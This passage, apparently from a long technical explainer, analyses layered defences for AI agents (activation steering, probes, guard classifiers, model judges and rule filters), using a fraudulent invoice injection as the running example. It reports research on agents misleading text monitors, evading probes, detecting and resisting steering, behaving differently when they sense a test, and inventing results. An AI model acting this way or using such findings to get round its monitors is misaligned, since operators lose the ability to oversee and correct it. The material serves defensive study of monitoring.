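| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervention helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a 50-task pilot there with Qwen3-8B, it rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervention should help overall only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, of the time. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the rule correctly predicted a gain on the full benchmark, but the gain was only 2.8 points.

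Better prediction would not have solved the problem. On HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B scored 51% in one test with the trained predictor and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Even a perfect predictor would have added only 4 to 8 points. Almost all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, which often led agents to abandon an answer that was already correct. More detailed warnings made MiniMax-M2.1 perform even worse. Vasudev and colleagues recommend that a company test the intervention before turning it on, by running a pilot of at least 50 tasks with and without it.

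A larger study shows that intervening can be worthwhile if the moments are chosen carefully. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) inserted one of four kinds of advice at every possible step of 1,864 agent runs, then let each altered run finish. On tasks in simulated apps, advice at a random step of a successful run always lowered the average score, by up to 14 points for one agent and 32 for the other. They then trained a system to estimate where advice would help and limited how many successful runs it could interrupt. This system improved results in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points.

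These findings cast some doubt on the conclusion of DART's developers that a company could safely leave the reminder on all the time. When they gave the reminder to Qwen3-14B in 32 harmless situations, it still made a tool call every time and chose the same tool in 94% of cases. But they checked only the next tool call, not whether the agent eventually finished the job.

The rule also treats every failure as equally bad, which is wrong for security. On MT-AgentRisk, DART's reminder prevented attacks in 59% of harmful conversations and caused refusals in another 8% of harmless ones. If a successful attack were no worse than refusing a harmless task, DART would be worth using only if attacks made up more than 0.08/(0.59 + 0.08), or about 12%, of conversations. If an attack were 100 times as bad, that threshold would fall to about 0.14%, or one conversation in 740.

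A false alarm on the £4,200 transfer would delay the payment briefly, but a missed attack would lose the whole sum, so the company can reasonably hold the payment even on weak evidence. Most of the agent's searches and file edits carry much less risk. Halting the task at every false alarm there would lose a lot of useful work, so a reminder is the better choice if the model can handle one.

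## What each layer must trust and who can install it

A company can write a few lines of its own code to hold a £4,200 transfer, but it can steer the agent only if it can change the model's activations. Customers of a closed model can't do that, because the provider's API only lets them send and receive text. A rule for holding transfers depends on a correct list of approved accounts, while steering depends on a direction that has the intended effect inside the model.

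| Layer | What must be true for it to work | Access needed | Can a customer of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The direction controls the behaviour, and the model doesn't counteract the push | Read and change activations | No, unless the provider offers it |
| Probe | Activations differ between harmful and harmless cases in the same way as in the training examples | Read activations | No, though the provider may run its own |
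| Guard classifier | The danger is visible in the text and resembles what the classifier learned to flag | Prompts and responses | Yes |
| Trusted monitor | It is not on the agent's side, understands the action and is not fooled by the same text | The task record and the proposed action | Yes, but the record may leave out hidden reasoning |
| Rule-based action filter | Someone foresaw the danger, and the agent has no route round the filter | Control of the code that runs the tools | Yes, for tools that the customer runs |

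### Predicting harm and controlling it

A probe can succeed by detecting anything that tends to accompany harm, but steering works only if moving the activation along the chosen direction changes what the model does. Suppose the first entry of an activation is high when payment details come from an email, and the second determines whether the agent sends the money. If most frauds arrive by email, a probe that reads the first entry will predict fraud well. But lowering that entry would only reduce the probe's score without stopping the payment.

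Luo and colleagues rely heavily on this assumption, because they take their steering direction from the probe's own weights. Their probe has two weights for each entry of the activation, one for "harmful" and one for "harmless". They select the ten entries where these weights differ most and add the same number to all ten, regardless of which weight is larger. If a high value in one entry indicates harm and a high value in another indicates safety, adding the same number to both pushes the probe's score in opposite directions. The outside judge must then find a strength that happens to work. This may be one reason the chosen entries did only slightly better than random ones on Llama.

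In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports building three directions related to a model's awareness of being tested and using them both as probes and for steering. As probes, the three together distinguished test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5 from real coding sessions. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in 200 test scenarios. Only one direction clearly had both expected effects, making the model mention being tested less often and misbehave more. Another increased misbehaviour without significantly reducing the mentions. The third had no more effect than unrelated control directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

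The steering was weak, and we can't tell from the combined probe score how well each direction predicts by itself. Even so, an operator should test how a direction affects behaviour before steering with it, however well it works as a probe. In Luo and colleagues' injection test, by contrast, steering worked on attacks that the probe did not reliably flag.

Steering also creates a security risk, because anyone who can change a model's activations can weaken its refusals as well as strengthen them.

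### What activations add to the text

It is tempting to think that a probe has access to information that no reader of the text could have. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains why this is wrong if the reader has all the text. Let O be everything the model has read, including its own earlier output. Let A be its activations, and let Y be the fact a monitor wants to predict, such as whether the agent will pay the fraudster. The model computes A from O using fixed weights, so A = f(O), and therefore

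I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the amount of information A adds about Y once O is known. It is zero because anyone who knows O and f can compute A. A decision rule g based on activations is therefore also a decision rule based on text, since g(A) = g(f(O)). An ideal monitor that reads all the text can do at least as well as any probe.

Unlike an ideal monitor, a real one has limited computing power and training data. To reproduce a probe's score, a text monitor would have to run the agent's model or learn to do something equivalent. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both of them, but finding them can take a huge amount of computing. A probe uses the results of computation the model has already done, so it can be small and fast to run, and may need fewer training examples. Gao accepts that this can help in practice. In two of Gao's four tests, using activations substantially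 improved detection at low false alarm rates, although none of the four monitors met Gao's full standard for a working alarm.

The equation no longer holds if the monitor sees less than the model did. Let O′ be the text the monitor sees and M the text it is missing. The activations depend on both, so they can now add information, but only up to a limit:

I(Y; A | O′) ≤ I(Y; M | O′)

Activations can't reveal more about Y than the missing text would. Suppose a judge sees the proposed transfer but not the email, half of all such transfers are fraudulent, and the email's wording would settle the question. The email then provides one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The activations provide between zero and one bit, depending on how much of the relevant wording they reflect.

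The simplest remedy is to give the judge the email. That isn't always possible, because a long task may not fit in the judge's context, or the provider may hide the agent's reasoning. The judge in OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, works from a condensed record of the session. A probe is most valuable in such cases because it could detect signs of something the judge never receives.

The argument also assumes that the ideal monitor has the agent's weights, which a real judge doesn't. Two models can read the same email, and one may pay while the other asks the supplier to confirm. The activations could help a judge tell which kind of model it is monitoring, even if it has already read all the text. This matters most when the agent may have aims that its operators don't know about. But Gao cautions that a probe's success is not in itself evidence of hidden intent.

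### If the agent works against its operators

In the invoice fraud, the agent is honest but deceived. An agent with harmful aims could mislead text monitors, because it writes much of what they read. A fixed rule would still block a transfer to an unapproved account, as long as the agent could not edit the list of approved accounts or reach the bank another way.

A trusted monitor must not favour the agent. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested for one form of favouritism by having Claude models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user. The models were told that the author was either Claude or another company's model. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 higher when told that Claude had written them, a difference that would rarely change a verdict. But the test measured leniency towards a name, not willingness to help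 another model deceive people. A company can reduce both risks by using a monitor from a different developer.

Probes have an advantage here because a model can't choose its activations as directly as its words, though it may still have some influence over them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The word was detectable in the activations in both cases, but the signal was weaker when the models were told not to think about it. Other researchers have found that models can learn to evade probes through training.

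An agent might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Operators use tests to tune every layer, so this could make every layer look more effective than it is. In the September system card, Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of testing with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. A Claude-based investigator used it on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1.

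In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, repeatedly directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the model's activations as representing "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In another case, the model claimed to have run simulations comparing two strategies for a computer game, but the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was inventing the results.

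A text monitor could have caught the invented results, because the full transcript would have shown that the model had no way to run code. The first case is harder to catch because the text gave no sign until much later, when the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage on whether the whole conversation was a role-play or a consistency test.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. In some transcripts, the model appeared to believe the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

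The readings are uncertain. In the June system card, Anthropic compared three measures of test awareness: descriptions of activations, probes, and the model's own answers when asked how realistic the situation seemed. Each distinguished tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly. Anthropic suggests they may capture different kinds of awareness or be noisy.

All three scores were higher in more suspicious scenarios. A probe or steering direction may therefore partly represent "this looks like a test" if its harmful examples come from contrived tests and its harmless ones from ordinary work. Taking both kinds of example from equally realistic settings would reduce the problem.

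Steering the model away from test awareness modestly increased misbehaviour, which suggests that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified the problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. A judge that read the reasoning could still have caught those cases.

### Whether models notice steering

An agent that can tell when its operators are steering it could behave well at those times and misbehave at others. Lindsey tested whether Claude models can notice a change to their activations. He told them that researchers might inject a "thought", then added a direction representing a concept to their activations and asked whether they detected anything. In one trial, the direction represented text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did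 so at the start of its answer, before its own words could have revealed the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable but suggests it may grow as models improve.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injections in open models to the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training only to imitate good answers did not produce it.

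Models may be better at detecting injections than their answers suggest. When the researchers weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, it detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what they can detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found internal signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model even when the model denied that anything had happened. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false reports. An operator therefore can't conclude that steering has gone unnoticed just because the model doesn't mention it.

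Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of concepts not in its training data to detecting 95.5%, with no false reports. But the skill was narrow. When the researchers calculated directions in other ways, Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of those that resembled its training directions and less than 10% of those that did not.

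It is less clear what the models are noticing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by recognising that its state was unusual, because only injections made it unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect something unusual, not specifically a change to their activations.

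This is somewhat reassuring for operators who use steering, because an agent that confuses steering with a strange prompt can't reliably tell when they are intervening. It might still act on the suspicion that something is wrong, even without knowing the cause.

### Whether models resist steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, although the steering was still on. The second attempt was much better but included an irrelevant law from optics.

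Llama 3.3 70B made a successful correction of this kind in 3.8% of responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues counted only corrections that the model announced, so they may have missed others. They also can't say whether size, design or training explains the larger model's higher rate.

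Much of this resistance seems to come from the model processing its own output. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, against 2% to 3% for the steered model in the same comparison. The unsteered copy could therefore identify the text as off topic without detecting any steering.

To find out what happens after a correction, they scored how relevant the text was while steering continued. The average was 8.7 out of 100 when no useful text came first, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 in the model's own corrected answers. Having relevant text earlier in the context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

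McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama towards irrelevant topics. Telling it to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself drifting raised its rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Companies often give agents similar instructions to stay on task. These could weaken the defence if an agent steered towards caution treats its doubts about an invoice as a distraction. But irrelevant topics are easy to recognise as mistakes. The researchers have not tested steering for safety, where the encouraged response, such as checking an account number, may fit the task well.

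Noticing steering does not necessarily help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of their models towards wrong answers to factual questions. After learning to detect steering, all five gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often. This was partly because strong steering often garbled the original models' output, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The training also damaged the models in other ways. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%.

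Resistance is therefore a smaller practical problem today than choosing the right direction, layer and strength. That could change, because McKenzie and colleagues found the strongest resistance in the largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B, which is far less capable than the models that now run most agents. Developers could also train models to answer correctly despite steering, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa propose for models that notice steering but don't resist it. This might protect a model from tampering, but it would probably also make helpful steering less effective.

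### What a model's provider can do

The provider of a closed model can install every layer in the table. It can also change the model's behaviour without its customers knowing, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company wanted to prevent the model from speeding up the development of competing frontier models. According to the original system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but less effectively. Anthropic would do this through methods such as altered prompts, steering or light fine-tuning, without telling users. By contrast, cybersecurity and biology requests that triggered its classifiers went visibly to a weaker model.

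Gizmodo reported that Anthropic apologised after widespread criticism and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and users are told each time. A later post by Willison says that developers who use the API receive a reason for the refusal.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly conflicted with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about where it falls short. Training a model to be honest is therefore not enough if the provider can later change its behaviour in secret. A customer's own monitor would have had little chance of detecting the safeguard, since it would have received only a weaker answer with no sign of the cause.

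The episode also illustrates a technical risk, as Anthropic's revised system card reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic does not say which method was responsible, but Luo and colleagues' steered agents had a similar problem with garbled output.

### What customers and open-weight deployers can do

An API customer can add outside layers, but it can't read activations or check what the provider does with them. It may benefit from the provider's probes, such as those Anthropic runs on tool results, but it can't set their thresholds or retrain them on fake invoices.

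Outside researchers face the same barrier. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment directly, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access to the model. They used open models instead, so their results don't settle what Claude can detect.

A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers can use every layer of defence, but it also takes on work that a closed provider would do. Ordinary serving software takes in text and returns text, so the company needs a version that can read and change activations at a chosen layer of the model. Servers usually process several requests together, so the software must steer the suspicious one without affecting the others. Luo and colleagues' method needs still more software support, because it applies steering to every token in the context and tries several strengths for each flagged step.

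Some companies could use a hosted service to access an open model's internals without running the model themselves. McKenzie and colleagues used one such service, Ember, from the interpretability company Goodfire, to find internal features linked to self-correction in Llama 3.3 70B. Customers would have to trust the host to apply the right steering, much as API customers trust a closed provider.

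### Model updates and removable layers

Probes and steering directions are specific to one set of weights. After an update, the company has to run its labelled examples through the new model, collect the activations and fit the probe again. It must then reset the alarm threshold using harmless tasks and, for steering, repeat the search for a layer and strength. An old direction may still work after a small update, but the company has to test it to find out.

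Even light training can make an old direction useless for a particular purpose. Fonseca Rivera and Africa worked out how injected concepts changed as they passed through the layers of Gemma 2 9B, before and after training the model to detect steering. Adding the final-layer direction calculated from the trained model triggered that model's detection report, but adding the one calculated from the original model did not.

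Outside layers need less maintenance, since the company can keep the same rules and written policies. It should still retest a model judge, because a new agent may make different mistakes or describe its actions differently. An API customer has to watch for the provider's updates, while a company with its own copy of an open model can decide when to change it.

Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can also remove its protections, by leaving out a probe, turning off steering, deleting a guard classifier or calling the tools without a filter. A developer that publishes a model therefore can't rely on any of these layers to stop a user who wants to misuse it. The company with the invoice is in a better position, because it wants the protections and controls the servers. It must still keep the agent and any intruder from reaching the settings that turn the protections off.

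## Computing cost, delay and false alarms

A company that runs its own model can install any of these layers, but each one uses computing power, adds delay or interrupts harmless work. A probe or a steering vector adds almost nothing to the agent's computing. Responding to an alarm can be a far greater burden than running the detector, especially if the alarm is false.

### Computing cost per token

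Suppose the agent uses a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, with 70 billion weights. Each weight accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. If each activation has 8,192 entries, adding a steering vector at one layer takes 8,192 additions per token. A probe needs a multiplication and an addition for each entry, or about 16,000 operations. A guard classifier with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token.

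| Layer | Extra operations per token | Share of the agent's own computing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 8,000 | Under 0.00001% |
| Probe | 16,000 | About 0.00001% |
| Guard classifier reading every token | 16 billion | 11% |
| Guard classifier reading 5% of traffic | 0.8 billion on average | 0.6% |

The example assumes that the guard reads each token once, but an agent's guard may need to reread the whole record before every action. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, a guard that starts afresh each time reads 210,000 tokens instead of 20,000 and uses about 20% more computing than the agent. Serving software can avoid this by saving (caching) earlier computation and processing only the new text.

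Real guards vary widely in computing cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku raises computing costs by about 25%, while their smallest separate classifier adds about 0.6%. Their figure of 0.1% for a probe is only illustrative, because the true figure depends on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

Measurements of simple steering agree with the arithmetic. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, timed three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B, which is about the size of the model in the example. The model took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.62 and 61.29 with it, a difference they attribute to measurement noise. They generated one response at a time, so the result doesn't show how much steering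 would slow a busy server.

More elaborate steering can require much more computation. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that one method, which uses a second network to compute the direction, multiplies the computation required to process the prompt by 3.2 to 3.5. The paper's own method uses less computation at that stage but slows down every token the model generates, because it recomputes the push each time.

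Inefficient software can also cancel out the saving. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), steering took about a tenth of a millisecond per problem, yet the time to answer rose from 6.69 to 9.21 seconds. The prototype ran without caching, so the model reprocessed the whole text for every new token.

### What holds up an action

A check that takes a lot of compute need not delay the agent if it runs alongside it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small classifier can process the prompt on separate hardware while the main model does the same. During the response, a probe can score each token as the model generates it, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

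A company can't recall a £4,200 transfer as easily as it can cut off a sentence, so any check that might block a tool call like this has to finish before the call runs. The delay then depends largely on how much text the check generates. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guards on the same type of processor. Llama Guard 3 8B wrote about three tokens per verdict and took 0.15 seconds. The paper's own guard wrote about 78 tokens, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user, and took 1.57 seconds. The agent alone took 3.75 seconds per step, so the paper's guard made each step 42% longer.

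Several other projects have timed their checks. *Parallax* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combine fixed rules with a model judge. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes a small classifier that scans tool results, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard classifier that outputs a single token. The hardware differs, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

| Check | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules (*Parallax*) | Under 0.001 s per action |
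| Single-token guard classifier (*Persona Guardrail*) | 0.02–0.03 s per call, without network time |
| Small classifier on an ordinary processor (*AgentRedBench*) | 0.04 s per tool result |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 0.15 s per step |
| Guard trained on single steps (*StepGuard*) | 0.60 s per call |
| Model judge, Qwen 3.5 35B (*Agent-Sentry*) | 1.2 s per call |
| Guard that explains its verdict (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.57 s per step |
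| Model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 (*Parallax*) | 2.1 s per call |

These delays may be tolerable in an office task. StepGuard's calls, about four per AgentDojo task, took 2.53 seconds in total, or 7% of the task's running time. Guards that call a model repeatedly are much slower. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for robots and found that those that make a single call to a fine-tuned model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. A guard in which several models debate each instruction added 9.7 seconds, and one that reasons about every low-level movement added 22.8 seconds.

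DART, the detector that tracks how far activations have moved since the task began, added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, depending on the model. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* compares this with a defence that uses a second model to simulate what the agent might do next. Simulating three possible futures, each two steps long, took 6.7 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for a whole step by the Qwen3-8B agent. The simulation was a rough copy of an existing defence whose models were unavailable, so the original may be faster.

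DART could be faster too. Its developers timed it as a separate program that rereads the whole context at every step. If the software instead used the activation the agent had already computed, it would only need to multiply that activation by the direction, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds. Gao found that capturing activations this way from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no detectable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight.

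Searching for a steering strength takes longer than using a fixed one, because the agent has to generate its action again for every strength it tries. Luo and colleagues run such a search at every flagged step. Trying eight strengths at 3.9 seconds each would take about 31 seconds, plus the time for the outside judge to score the results. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes a search that needs less computation, which generates only the opening of a response at each strength and uses a predictor to choose which ones to complete.

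Operators can reduce the average delay by calling the slow check less often. In *Agent-Sentry*, sending every action to the judge would have added 2.4 seconds to an average run. The system settles most actions with faster checks and sends only 3.1% to the judge, which lowers the average added delay to 0.073 seconds per run. An action sent to the judge still waits the full 1.2 seconds.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement in a product. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the model judge. For other actions, the judge first gives a one-token verdict and writes its reasoning only if that verdict is to block. The two stages get the same input except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation. The judge still uses some extra tokens on each call, but Anthropic stopped charging most Claude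 Code subscribers for them in August 2026.

### False alarms over a long task

A false alarm rate that seems low for one step can be far too high for a whole task. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless step with probability p, it lets the step pass with probability 1 − p. If its mistakes at different steps are independent, it lets n harmless steps pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

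1 − (1 − p)^n

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. A company that pays 1,000 genuine invoices a month, with ten checks on each, would see false alarms on about 400 of them. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a twenty-step task at 5%, it would need a detector that wrongly flags only about 0.26% of steps.

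Mistakes in the same task are often related, though. An unusual supplier name, for example, might trigger the detector at every step. If every task had false alarms at all of its steps or at none, the rate per task would stay at 5%. If no task had more than one false alarm, the rate for a ten-step task would be 50%. Gao notes that the rate per step isn't enough to work out where a system falls between these limits. A company has to measure false alarms on complete tasks. DART avoids the problem by setting its threshold on whole runs.

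The same arithmetic applies to outside monitors. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. If calls are independent, the first stage alone would raise at least one false alarm in 59% of ten-call tasks, compared with 4% for both stages together. With both stages, the share would rise to 33% for tasks of 100 calls.

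Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for this improvement. The miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both stages on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

About 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto contained at least one denial, according to Anthropic. That figure includes correct denials, and Anthropic doesn't give the share that were mistakes.

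### An audit of activation alarms

In October 2026, Gao published an audit of whether activation monitors work as alarms when false alarms have to be rare. In each of four settings, Gao set thresholds using one group of harmless cases, then tested the monitors on new cases without changing the thresholds.

In one setting, which used AgentDojo, a Qwen2.5-7B agent read a tool result containing an injected instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor raised an alarm on any safe attempt, and as a catch if it raised one on any harmful attempt. Seventy-five cases had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one harmful attempt, and some had both.

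| Monitor | Caught at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |
| Activation at the last token | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) |
| Text and last-token activation | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) |
| Average activation over all tokens | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

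The monitor that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, yet it caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. This can happen because AUROC covers every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose a detector scores all ten harmful cases higher than 92 of 100 harmless ones but lower than the other eight. Its AUROC is 0.92, because the harmful case scores higher in 92% of harmful-harmless pairs. But a threshold that flags only five harmless cases has to lie above every harmful score, so it catches no harmful cases. Grouping the attempts makes it even harder to catch harmful cases without exceeding the false-alarm limit, since one high score among ten safe attempts is enough for a false alarm.

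At the 10% setting, three monitors raised about twice as many false alarms as Gao intended. One of them was the text-only monitor, so using activations was not the cause. The new cases apparently differed from those Gao used to set the thresholds. If both sets of cases had come from the same source, the last-token monitor would have a false alarm rate this high only 0.17% of the time.

The audit doesn't establish that activation alarms generally fail on agents. It used one small model and one type of attack, and it had fewer harmful cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had planned. It also allowed ten attempts per case, which makes it a stress test, since a company normally runs each task once. Neither monitor would offer much protection based on Gao's rescoring of the data with one attempt per case. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught five of 14 harmful cases and the combined monitor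 caught two, with no false alarms.

### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless cases

A threshold based on too few harmless cases may look safe only by luck. Suppose a company scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score, the most cautious choice these cases allow. The true false alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the m cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of harmless cases. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside that group, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95^m. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the company needs

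0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) ≈ 58.4

It therefore needs at least 59 cases. Certifying a 10% rate takes 29, and certifying 1% takes 299. The cases must be separate, so ten attempts at the same payment count as one. The calculation also holds only if future work resembles the sample. In the AgentDojo test, Gao had 100 harmless cases for setting thresholds, which was enough, but the 10% threshold still failed on new cases.

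In another of Gao's settings, agents worked in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and the activation monitor predicted whether they would fail. It reached an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. With so few, even the most cautious threshold would have had a 31% chance of exceeding a 5% false alarm rate. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, so its false alarm rate of zero could be mistaken for success.

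The minimum applies to any detector with an adjustable threshold, including a guard classifier. Meeting it does not show how many attacks the detector will catch.

### Where probes helped

Activations also improved detection in Gao's other two settings, which were recognising high-stakes requests and predicting, before Llama 3.2 3B began to answer, whether it would refuse a request.

| Task | Caught at the 5% setting, text only | Caught at the 5% setting, text and activations | Caught at the 10% setting, text only | Caught at the 10% setting, text and activations |
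|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 37.8% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 61.3% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 78.2% |

The gains are largest at the stricter setting, where they matter most to an operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms. The 10% result for high-stakes requests could be due to chance. For these requests, the text monitor relied only on the words used, so a stronger text monitor might close some of the gap. The refusal result is more convincing because its text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the test requests had appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% setting was similar without them, from 62.3% to 70.7%.

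None of the combined monitors reached Gao's target of an 80% detection rate. Gao came closer by training the refusal monitor to perform well at low false alarm rates instead of across all thresholds. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81.1% of refusals at the 10% setting instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data that Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse. Operators choosing between detectors should still compare how much each one catches at a false alarm rate they can tolerate, whatever their AUROCs.

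### What a false trigger costs

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on how much each one disrupts the task. In auto mode, a mistaken block usually leads to one retry, in which Claude reads the reason for the denial and looks for another way to proceed. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks a person. If Claude is running without a user interface, the software ends the process instead.

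A retry helps only if there is another way to do the job. If the supplier in the invoice case really has changed banks, every correct attempt will propose the same new account, and the agent may soon reach the limit. The payment is then delayed until a person reviews it, but the company can see what has happened and approve the transfer.

A false trigger for steering can be harder to notice, because the agent keeps working with altered activations. Herbster and colleagues tested a method that steers a token towards honesty only if its activation falls below a set boundary. On Llama 3.3 70B, many ordinary tokens fell below the boundary even though the answers needed no correction. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. An agent with the same problem might enter a wrong amount on an invoice, and no denial would prompt it to try again. With Luo and colleagues'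 method, a false trigger would also start a search over steering strengths. Their judge might reject a garbled action, but the harmless step would still wait until the search finished.

The damage from false triggers depends on how the method sets the size of the push. The method that did badly on MMLU moves every token below the boundary to the same target, so even a token that just misses the boundary gets a large push. Herbster and colleagues also tested a version that pushes each token in proportion to its shortfall. This version hardly changes borderline tokens, and it scored 78.9% on MMLU. When they steered towards compassion instead of honesty, the same-target method scored 78.3% and the proportional one 82.1%. A proportional push makes false triggers less harmful, but the company still has to measure their effect separately for each direction it uses.

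## Whether layers fail on the same inputs: the arithmetic and a seven-layer test

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. To work out how many attacks get past two layers, a company needs to know how often each layer misses an attack and how much their misses overlap.

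### The joint miss rate

The simplest way to estimate a stack's protection is to multiply its layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) does this with made-up figures. If a model refuses 60% of attacks, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, the share that gets past all three is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

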